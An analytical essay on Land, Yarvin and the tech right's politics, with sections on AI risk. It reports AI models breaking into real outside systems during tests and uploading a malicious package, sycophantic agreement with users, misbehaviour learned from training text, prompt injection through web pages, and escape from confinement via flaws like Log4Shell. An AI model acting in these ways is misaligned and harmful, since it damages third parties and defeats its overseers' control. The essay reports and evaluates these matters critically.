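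Land believes, as Kritik Bakış puts it, that superintelligence is going to kill us all. In "Pythia Unbound" he discusses a scenario that researchers at Bostrom's institute had offered as a warning. In it, an AI answers questions and gets a reward whenever someone presses a button. It gives helpful answers until people trust it, then supplies the genetic template for a supposed cure that is really a tiny machine. The machine multiplies and turns the Earth into equipment for pressing and guarding the button. Land sides with the AI. His only objection is that it should ignore the button so that it can turn the solar system into computing machinery.

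Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's research institute, has written at length about Land and takes a position between his and Bostrom's. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she argues that values change as intelligence grows but do not all converge. One of her reasons is that people state their values in terms of what they think exists. A missionary who wants to save souls and then stops believing in souls has to work out what, if anything, she wanted all along, and her old goal does not settle the answer. A superintelligence that wants to make paperclips might have the same problem once it understood physics better than we do.

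Taylor's evidence against full convergence comes from logical induction, an algorithm that estimates the probability of mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs. The estimates become more consistent with one another the longer it runs. But some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the estimates for these can settle at very different values.

She also points out that we can't separate an agent's values from its beliefs by observing its behaviour. In the standard theory, an agent weights how much it cares about each outcome by how likely it thinks that outcome is. If someone doubles the odds they give to rain and halves the importance of everything that happens when it rains, they will make the same choices. Taylor takes this as evidence against a clean split between beliefs, which intelligence improves, and values, which it doesn't change.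 It is weaker evidence than the missionary's problem, as she partly admits, because two descriptions can fit the same behaviour without either changing as the agent gets smarter.

She guesses that values lie at about three degrees on a scale where Land's view is at zero and Bostrom's is at ninety, though she says it is unclear what question she is answering with that number. Replying to the post, the researcher Wei Dai said that if superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those values could be called ours, then giving AI the right ones matters as much as ever. In practice, that puts *The Obliqueness Thesis* much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Land's.

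### Hyperstition, and an experiment on it

The CCRU used the word "hyperstition" for a fiction or belief that helps to make itself true by changing what people do. For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the run that ruins it. Land's stranger version involves entities that the CCRU called Lemurs. He told Sobchak that they are not metaphors and that "time-traveling AIs from the future" is roughly the idea. As evidence that people receive messages from outside, he tells a story about a Canadian psychology professor whose students invented a religion, performed its rituals and began to notice unexplained coincidences. But people who perform rituals together will be looking for coincidences, and the story has no control group.

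People who discuss AI safety have borrowed the word, without the time travel, for a worry about language models. These models learn from text on the internet, which includes many stories and essays about AI turning against its makers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* explains that a model may learn from this material how AIs are expected to behave, and then behave that way. In 2025 Scott Alexander's grants programme gave $5,000 to a project to generate about five thousand novels in which AI goes well.

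In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied only the material about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 percent to 9 percent. The later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to be a helpful assistant, reduced these differences but did not remove them. In their online summary of the paper, the researchers add that misbehaviour also fell when they filtered out most of the text about AI. When they trained the finished models further on harmless material, the models drifted back towards their earlier behaviour.

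The filtering result matters most because it suggests that ordinary writing about AI has an effect, not only documents made up for an experiment. The models were small by 2026 standards, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a leading model. Still, hyperstition in this modest sense seems to be real. The cause comes before the effect, as usual, and developers can change the effect by choosing different text, which counts against Land's claim that we can only move with the process.

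### Yarvin's case that AI cannot escape

Yarvin regards AI risk as a modern version of the golem legend. His Gray Mirror essay "Do not punch rationalists" replies to a list of dangers that Yudkowsky published in June 2022. Yarvin doesn't believe in the risk because he thinks that the returns to intelligence diminish and that AIs are "natural slaves", a phrase he takes from Aristotle.

Yarvin uses "natural slave" to mean something that is easy to enslave and keep enslaved. He argues that a program can affect the world only through the channels its owner gives it. His example is the GET request, which a browser sends to load a web page. Other kinds of request can place orders or send emails, but a GET request in principle only reads. An AI limited to GET requests could therefore learn from the whole internet without being able to email anyone. Yarvin compares every program to a person born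 wearing an exploding collar, whose master doesn't need to be smarter than the slave. He also asks why anyone would give real powers to a machine they couldn't understand.

After readers pointed out that some servers do act on GET requests, Yarvin conceded the point in a follow-up, *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, but kept his conclusion. He wrote that there must be servers that the right request could break into, but that infinite intelligence would not be infinitely better at finding them. A reader of the follow-up answered with Log4Shell, a flaw that had been in widely used logging software since 2013 but came to light only in December 2021. An attacker could take over a server just by sending a GET request that made it log a particular line of text.

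In the follow-up, he mainly argues that intelligence has diminishing returns, and that the smartest living people are already near the point where more of it would add little. One reason is that a machine trying to get a system administrator to do something can only send messages that the administrator won't find weird, and the range of those messages depends on the administrator's mind, however clever the machine is. The other is that intelligence can't fully make up for missing information. If nobody had ever seen the Emperor of China's nose, a brilliant AI could study his relatives' portraits and DNA and make an excellent guess at its length, but his doctor could always get a more accurate answer by measuring it with calipers.

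The point about the administrator holds for a single administrator, but a machine can write to thousands of them. Criminals of ordinary intelligence already work this way. If each administrator had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling for a message, and their responses were independent, the chance of fooling at least one out of 5,000 would be more than 99 percent.

Yarvin ends by telling effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, to work for monarchy instead. He argues that governments have the most power and that effective organisations have one person in charge. A reader replied that this power also makes government potentially the most destructive organisation.

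### How the argument looks in 2026

Yarvin asked who would give real powers to a black box. Companies and ordinary users now do so every day when they let AI agents run programs, use the internet and send emails, because an assistant that can only read cannot book a flight. Land's feedback loop explains this better than anything in Yarvin's essays. A firm that tightly restricts its AI agents will lose customers to one that lets them do more.

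Even people who mean to keep an AI confined make mistakes. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had accidentally connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide it. CNN had already reported a similar break-in in "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (August 2026). Yarvin could say that the slaves did not revolt, since they were pursuing tasks that their masters had set, but the break-ins still contradict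 his argument that an AI could not do such things to the outside world, whatever its goals.

Yarvin's claim that extra intelligence stops being useful near the top of the human range has held up less well. He wrote that above the level of a very smart person, relatively few patterns would be left to find. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's release of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Specialists had been trying to settle it since 2002. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. "Has an artificial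 intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reported that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. At least in mathematics, experts had missed a five-page argument.

However, proofs do not weaken Yarvin's best argument, the one about the Emperor's nose, because mathematics does not depend on measurement. Yudkowsky had described an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, gets proteins back and uses them to build microscopic machines that kill everyone. Yarvin replied that nobody can design such machines by calculation alone, because simulating atoms accurately takes far too much computing power. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from shapes that biologists had already worked out by experiment.

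He exaggerated when he said that AlphaFold has no clue about proteins unlike those in its training data, but he was right that experiments remain necessary. In 2023 Joseph Watson and colleagues used AI to design new proteins that would attach to chosen targets. About a fifth of the designs they tested worked, a far better rate than earlier methods had managed, but they still had to make the proteins to find out which ones were good. Intelligence reduces the number of experiments needed but doesn't eliminate them. This makes Yudkowsky's single email very unlikely to work at the first attempt. The need for experiments is less reassuring if an AI can order a thousand of them, or has people willing to run them for it.

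### Yarvin in 2026

In an interview with the podcaster Peter McCormack, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in February, Yarvin says that AI "really works" and no longer talks about it as a toy. He says he uses it professionally, though not in his writing. He adds that well-run countries would not constantly need new technology to bail them out.

Yarvin has also called AI a "resource curse", because it destroys the demand for labour. Economists use the term for what often happens to oil-rich countries. A government that lives on oil money does not need its people to be productive, so it can neglect them. This worry is especially serious for Yarvin's own design, because the company-state has a financial reason to treat residents well only while they are productive. If machines do the work, most residents could become "wards", whom he proposed to keep in sealed cells.

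On 13 January 2026 Yarvin posted "Redpilling Claude" on Gray Mirror. Redpilling is right-wing slang, which he helped to popularise, for revealing a hidden truth to someone. In a conversation with Claude, he argues it out of what he considers its progressive assumptions, and it comes to agree with him.

Claude's agreement is weak evidence that Yarvin was right. A chatbot produces each reply from its fixed training and the text of the conversation so far, so once it has conceded several points, it is more likely to concede another. Training can also encourage agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that five AI assistants tended to adjust their answers to a user's stated opinions, and that human raters sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. A socialist could test this by arguing with Claude just as patiently from the other side. If Claude agreed with the socialist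 too, we could learn nothing about politics from its agreement with Yarvin.

*In Defense of Mencius Moldbug* (2026), a blog post that an AI model mostly wrote, points out that the conversion disappears when Yarvin closes the window. But he can paste the transcript into a new conversation, and once it is online, a developer may include it in the training data for a later model.

The episode also counts against his older argument that whoever has the code to the collar is the master. If a user can talk Claude out of views that Anthropic trained into it, Anthropic is not the only one with the code. A stranger can try the same thing by hiding instructions in a web page or email that will be read by an agent with access to its owner's accounts.

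## What the tech right took from neoreaction

Journalists often present Yarvin as the philosopher of the tech right, the technology founders and investors who back right-wing politics. Some of these people have financial or personal ties to Yarvin or Land, others have cited one of them in public, and the rest have ideas that merely look similar. Money alone is weak evidence of belief, because an investor can fund a man's software without sharing his politics. Similar ideas don't establish influence either, since two people may have read the same older books. A public citation is stronger evidence if the speaker goes on to use the idea.

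### Peter Thiel's money

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, wrote in his April 2009 essay "The Education of a Libertarian" that freedom and democracy are no longer compatible. He thought voters would never choose a small state. He partly blamed the growth of welfare and votes for women, though he added after protests that he did not want to disenfranchise anyone. He argued that libertarians should stop trying to win elections and find somewhere else to live, whether on the internet, in outer space or at sea. In 2008 he had given $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which hoped to build floating towns outside any country's waters. A family that disliked its town could easily leave by towing its house to another.

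Thiel's 2009 essay resembles Yarvin's writing, but the evidence here does not show that Yarvin influenced it. The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley* treats the essay's remark about democracy as a sign of his influence, but Thiel neither mentions Yarvin nor proposes a ruler with total power. Libertarians also wanted to escape the state long before Yarvin had a blog. *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, predicted that digital money would let rich people choose among governments, and Thiel later wrote a preface for it.

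In 2013, Yarvin founded a company called Tlon to develop Urbit, with investment from Thiel's firm Founders Fund and, according to The Information, from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm Marc Andreessen co-founded. In emails that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, Yarvin said he had watched the 2016 election at Thiel's house and described Thiel as "fully enlightened" but careful. This is only Yarvin's account, given privately to a far-right journalist.

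Yarvin designed Urbit to free people from their accounts with large platforms. Each user runs a personal server and owns its address, which nobody can confiscate without the user's cryptographic key. The address system has 256 "galaxies" at the top. Each galaxy can issue 255 "stars", and each star can issue 65,535 "planets" for individual users, which makes about 4.3 billion planets. The limited supply is meant to deter spam. If an address costs ten dollars and a spammer can earn only five before everyone blocks it, the spammer loses money.

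Urbit's design seems to reflect Yarvin's politics. Control of the network is explicit, tradable property, as formalism requires. The owners of galaxies vote on the rules, and a planet's owner who dislikes a star can move to another. In the code, the ranks are named czar, king, duke, earl and pawn. In a 2021 study, Harrison Smith and Roger Burrows treat Urbit as a neoreactionary design for exit. But ordinary web addresses are also scarce and tradable, and a venture capitalist could have invested just because they hoped a new network would become valuable.

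Programmers have argued about whether to judge Urbit separately from Yarvin, its author. In 2015 the organiser of Strange Loop, a conference in St. Louis, withdrew an invitation for Yarvin to talk about Urbit, saying that his presence would overshadow the talk. In 2016 LambdaConf's organisers kept their invitation to him because reviewers had chosen his talk without seeing his name, and several speakers and sponsors pulled out.

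### The network state

Balaji Srinivasan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, knew about neoreaction early. In a 2013 email to Yarvin, which the *New York Times* reported in 2021, he suggested setting the Dark Enlightenment's readers on a hostile reporter. Also in 2013, he gave a speech about Silicon Valley's "ultimate exit", using Hirschman's terms. His book *The Network State* (2022) describes an online community that buys land in many places and eventually seeks diplomatic recognition. This model shares much with Patchwork but also differs from it in major ways.

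| | Patchwork | Network state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A company takes over a city or country | A founder gathers members online |
| Territory | One block of land, including the people already on it | Scattered plots that members buy |
| Ruler | A Delegate with total power, whom shareholders can dismiss | A founder, within limits that members accept on joining |
| Consent | Residents have a contract, which the ruler can suspend | Members choose to sign up, and software enforces part of the agreement |
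| Leaving | To any state that will admit them | Usually back to ordinary life in a country where they are citizens |
| Force | The company's own army | At first, the host country's police and courts |

The most important difference is that Yarvin's company acquires people along with the land, whereas Srinivasan's founder has to persuade each person to join. But most of the members' protection comes from the host country, because they could take complaints to its courts or return to its territory. A network state that won full recognition would no longer answer to those courts, and children born there would never have consented to join. It would then be much more like a piece of Patchwork.

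Few projects are likely to get that far, because the host country can withdraw its permission. Honduras passed a law allowing privately run zones, and a fund with money from Thiel, Andreessen and Srinivasan backed one of them, Próspera. The Honduran Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the country's Supreme Court struck the zones down in 2024. Thiel moved to Buenos Aires in April 2026. Argentina's government has proposed guaranteeing foreign investors thirty years without regulatory changes, though there is no evidence that Thiel drafted or lobbied for the plan. Writing about Thiel, Brock (2026) notes in *The Tech Right Is Over* that such a promise needs a state strong enough to hold later governments to it.

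### Land's engine, with people kept in

Land's influence on the tech right is easier to show than Yarvin's, because Andreessen cites Land. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023) takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and lists him among the movement's patron saints. Andreessen keeps Land's feedback loop but changes the outcome. In the manifesto, the machine serves people, and Andreessen wants the human population to grow to at least 50 billion.

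He does not explain why it would keep serving them. Markets respond to what people want when they have money to spend, and most people get their money by working. If AI could do their jobs more cheaply, the machine could keep growing while serving only those who owned shares or received public support. Land at least acknowledges this problem, since he expects capital to discard people once it no longer needs them.

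Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for the fastest possible technological progress, keeps more of Land's ideas. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name "Beff Jezos". The movement's 2022 statement of principles looks forward to a "technocapital singularity" and declares no particular loyalty to biological life. It replaces Land's philosophy of capital with the claim that thermodynamics favours civilisations that capture and use more energy. Even if that were true, it wouldn't follow that anyone should try to bring such civilisations about. In practice, e/acc's followers mostly campaign for open AI models and against regulation, and promise people abundance.

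Andreessen argues that AI will save lives, so slowing it down is "a form of murder". *Am I Supposed To Take Curtis Yarvin Seriously?* (Drezner, 2025) calls that line insane. The argument fails even if we judge a delay only by the number of lives saved. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI will one day prevent every death, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.73 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion). To reject the delay, Andreessen would have to argue that it reduces the danger by less than that, but his manifesto instead lists "existential risk" among the ideas it opposes.

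### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel also opposes slowing AI, but his argument is about government. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, he argued that fear of catastrophe could bring the Antichrist to power. In an earlier interview with the Hoover Institution, he described the Antichrist as someone who seeks to create a single world state.

Peter Thiel argues that people will ask for a global authority because nuclear weapons, climate change and AI frighten them and no country can contain these dangers alone. The authority would need to watch laboratories, computers and payments everywhere. It would promise "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Once it existed, there would be no other country to flee to and none strong enough to overthrow it. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes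 Thiel calling Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

Thiel admits that the argument works without the theology. Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025) quotes a passage from the *Washington Post* in which he says that a world state might turn the planet into a prison and would probably have very high taxes. But he thinks secular reasons will never scare people enough to make them resist.

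Thiel has since taken the lectures to Paris, Rome and Nashville. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), which draws on recordings that Politico obtained, reports that in Nashville he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026), a hostile account by someone who attended, says that on 12 October he traced the fear of science to the atom bomb and blamed people like Yudkowsky for holding back AI.

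His targets have said things that justify some of this worry. In 2019 Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that would let a few people destroy civilisation, and in 2023 Yudkowsky proposed a treaty that countries would enforce by bombing illegal data centres if necessary. But countries can sign a treaty about one danger without forming a world state. Every member of the United Nations has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and all of them still set their own taxes. AI would be harder to police, because the same chips have many harmless uses. However, the largest models need enormous data centres, so inspectors could start with those and leave personal computers alone.

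Thiel also considers only one route to the tyranny he fears. Another route is that a government or company with AI far more capable than anyone else's might be able to dominate all the others, and a race without rules makes this more likely. Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian who has debated Thiel for years, offers a historical warning in Bullard's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*. He explains that the German jurist Carl Schmitt supported Hitler partly to prevent a world state, and that Nazi crimes then led the world to create the United Nations.

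Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his businesses. This resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't refute Thiel. Lichtenberg's claim that the theory closes the debate is more persuasive, since nobody can discuss the details of a regulation with someone who thinks it serves the Antichrist.

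Thiel builds his argument from Schmitt, the Bible and his teacher René Girard, who held that people copy one another's desires and so become rivals. The argument does not depend on neoreaction. Thiel calls himself a "humble classical liberal", and Reason reports that he worries that Vice President J.D. Vance is too close to the pope, because he fears a union of church and state. He and Yarvin both want many competing governments, but a libertarian could want that without having read Yarvin.

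### Vance, Masters and the civil service

Vance once worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and Blake Masters ran Thiel's foundation. Both stood for the Senate in 2022, and Thiel spent $15 million supporting each. The Nation reported that both had favourably cited RAGE, Yarvin's slogan for retiring all government employees. Masters told voters that a friend had coined the acronym. On a podcast in 2021, Vance mentioned Yarvin and said that Trump, if he returned to office, should fire every mid-level bureaucrat, "replace them with our people" and defy the courts if they objected.

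These citations are public, and Vance, unlike Masters, won his election. But Vance changed Yarvin's idea. Yarvin wanted to close government institutions and pay their officials to leave, while Vance wanted to fill the posts with supporters. American presidents did this routinely until Congress began to restrict the practice in 1883.

On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump's second inauguration, his administration offered most civilian federal employees pay until the end of September if they resigned. It also dismissed many others and closed most of the foreign-aid agency USAID. In November Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that about 317,000 employees had left that year and 68,000 had joined, a net loss of about a tenth of the workforce.

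The January offer has closer precedents than RAGE, though both involve paying people to leave. Bill Clinton's administration cut more than 400,000 federal jobs in the 1990s, partly with buyouts. The January offer's subject line, "Fork in the Road", was the one Elon Musk had used for an ultimatum to Twitter's staff in 2022. Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team behind many of the cuts. RAGE also called for removing all employees at once, whereas roughly nine in ten stayed.

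Better evidence comes from inside DOGE. According to The Bulwark, a senior adviser there told the *Washington Post* that it was "an open secret" that everyone in policymaking roles had read Yarvin, and that his theory had helped people on the ground to act. The adviser was anonymous, and "everyone" is probably an exaggeration, but the claim is that people used Yarvin's ideas as well as read them. But The Bulwark also notes that Yarvin had not met Musk by January 2025 and that he called accounts of his relationship with Vance overstated. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Musk had consulted Yarvin about starting a third party, but by then Musk had left the government.

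### Yarvin's verdict on Trump

In March 2025 Yarvin gave the administration a C minus, and his opinion of it has since worsened. *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin* (Beauchamp, 2026) describes a long essay from August 2026 in which Yarvin distinguishes "petty" politics, which follows regular procedures, from "grand" politics, in which everything can change. He thinks petty politics always stalls and only a new monarchist order can save America.

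The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *The midterm postmortem*, Yarvin (2026) responded that the Democrats are an army while the Republicans share only a label, because each Republican politician raises his own money and pursues his own agenda. He dismissed most of Trump's executive orders as vanity, with USAID as an exception, and wrote that the president is "quite firmly chained". He argued that Trump should resign at once so that Vance can run in 2028 as the incumbent. He expects a permanent one-party state if the Republicans lose that election.

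Beauchamp replies that calling parties armies adds nothing, because every election is a contest for power. He also says Yarvin gives no evidence that radicals have taken over the Democratic Party. Its House members had just chosen Hakeem Jeffries, a moderate, as their candidate for Speaker by 251 votes to 11. Yarvin's claim that Democrats in Congress vote with absolute discipline is also false, since eight senators from their caucus broke with their leaders to end a government shutdown in November 2025.

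Beauchamp goes too far in saying the essay contains no thought. A party whose politicians depend on their own donors may well be hard to lead, and one could test that. But the essay gives no reason to think a single defeat would finish the party. The Republicans lost the presidency and seats in both houses in 2008, and won back the House two years later.

Yarvin's disappointment shows that the administration was not carrying out his plan, but not that officials ignored him, since writers often dislike what their readers do. In his new essay, he no longer expects Washington simply to obey an elected dictator, which is a concession to his critics. He says a president needs either a Congress that passes whatever the White House writes or a new reading of the constitution that frees him from Congress and the courts.

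### Ideas or permission

The Bulwark argues that Yarvin gave the tech right permission more than ideas. Many investors already disliked regulation and their employees' politics. If universities and newspapers are an illegitimate regime, as his theory of the Cathedral holds, supporting Trump is a form of resistance. Rosenberg's study cites Yarvin's influence on powerful people in the administration as a reason to take him seriously, but it examines the novelty of his thought, so it cannot show how much that influence mattered. Smith and Burrows suggest that *The Sovereign Individual* anticipated the politics of exit a quarter of a century before their study.

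One way to judge Yarvin's influence is to look for proposals that are distinctively his. Scott Alexander found none of the safeguards from Yarvin's old blog, such as shareholders and weapon locks, in the Trump administration, and the public programmes of Thiel, Andreessen and Vance do not include them either. The tech right took only a name for the enemy, a slogan about civil servants and the comparison of a president to a chief executive. That comparison is older than Yarvin's blog, since Ross Perot ran for president in 1992 on his record as a businessman.

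This mostly supports The Bulwark's view, though permission can have large effects. An official who wants to cut an agency may cut much deeper if he believes its staff have no right to be there. Historians would need memos or testimony about particular decisions to show that this happened. The DOGE adviser said officials could not publicly admit Yarvin's influence, so for now their silence is not good evidence either way.
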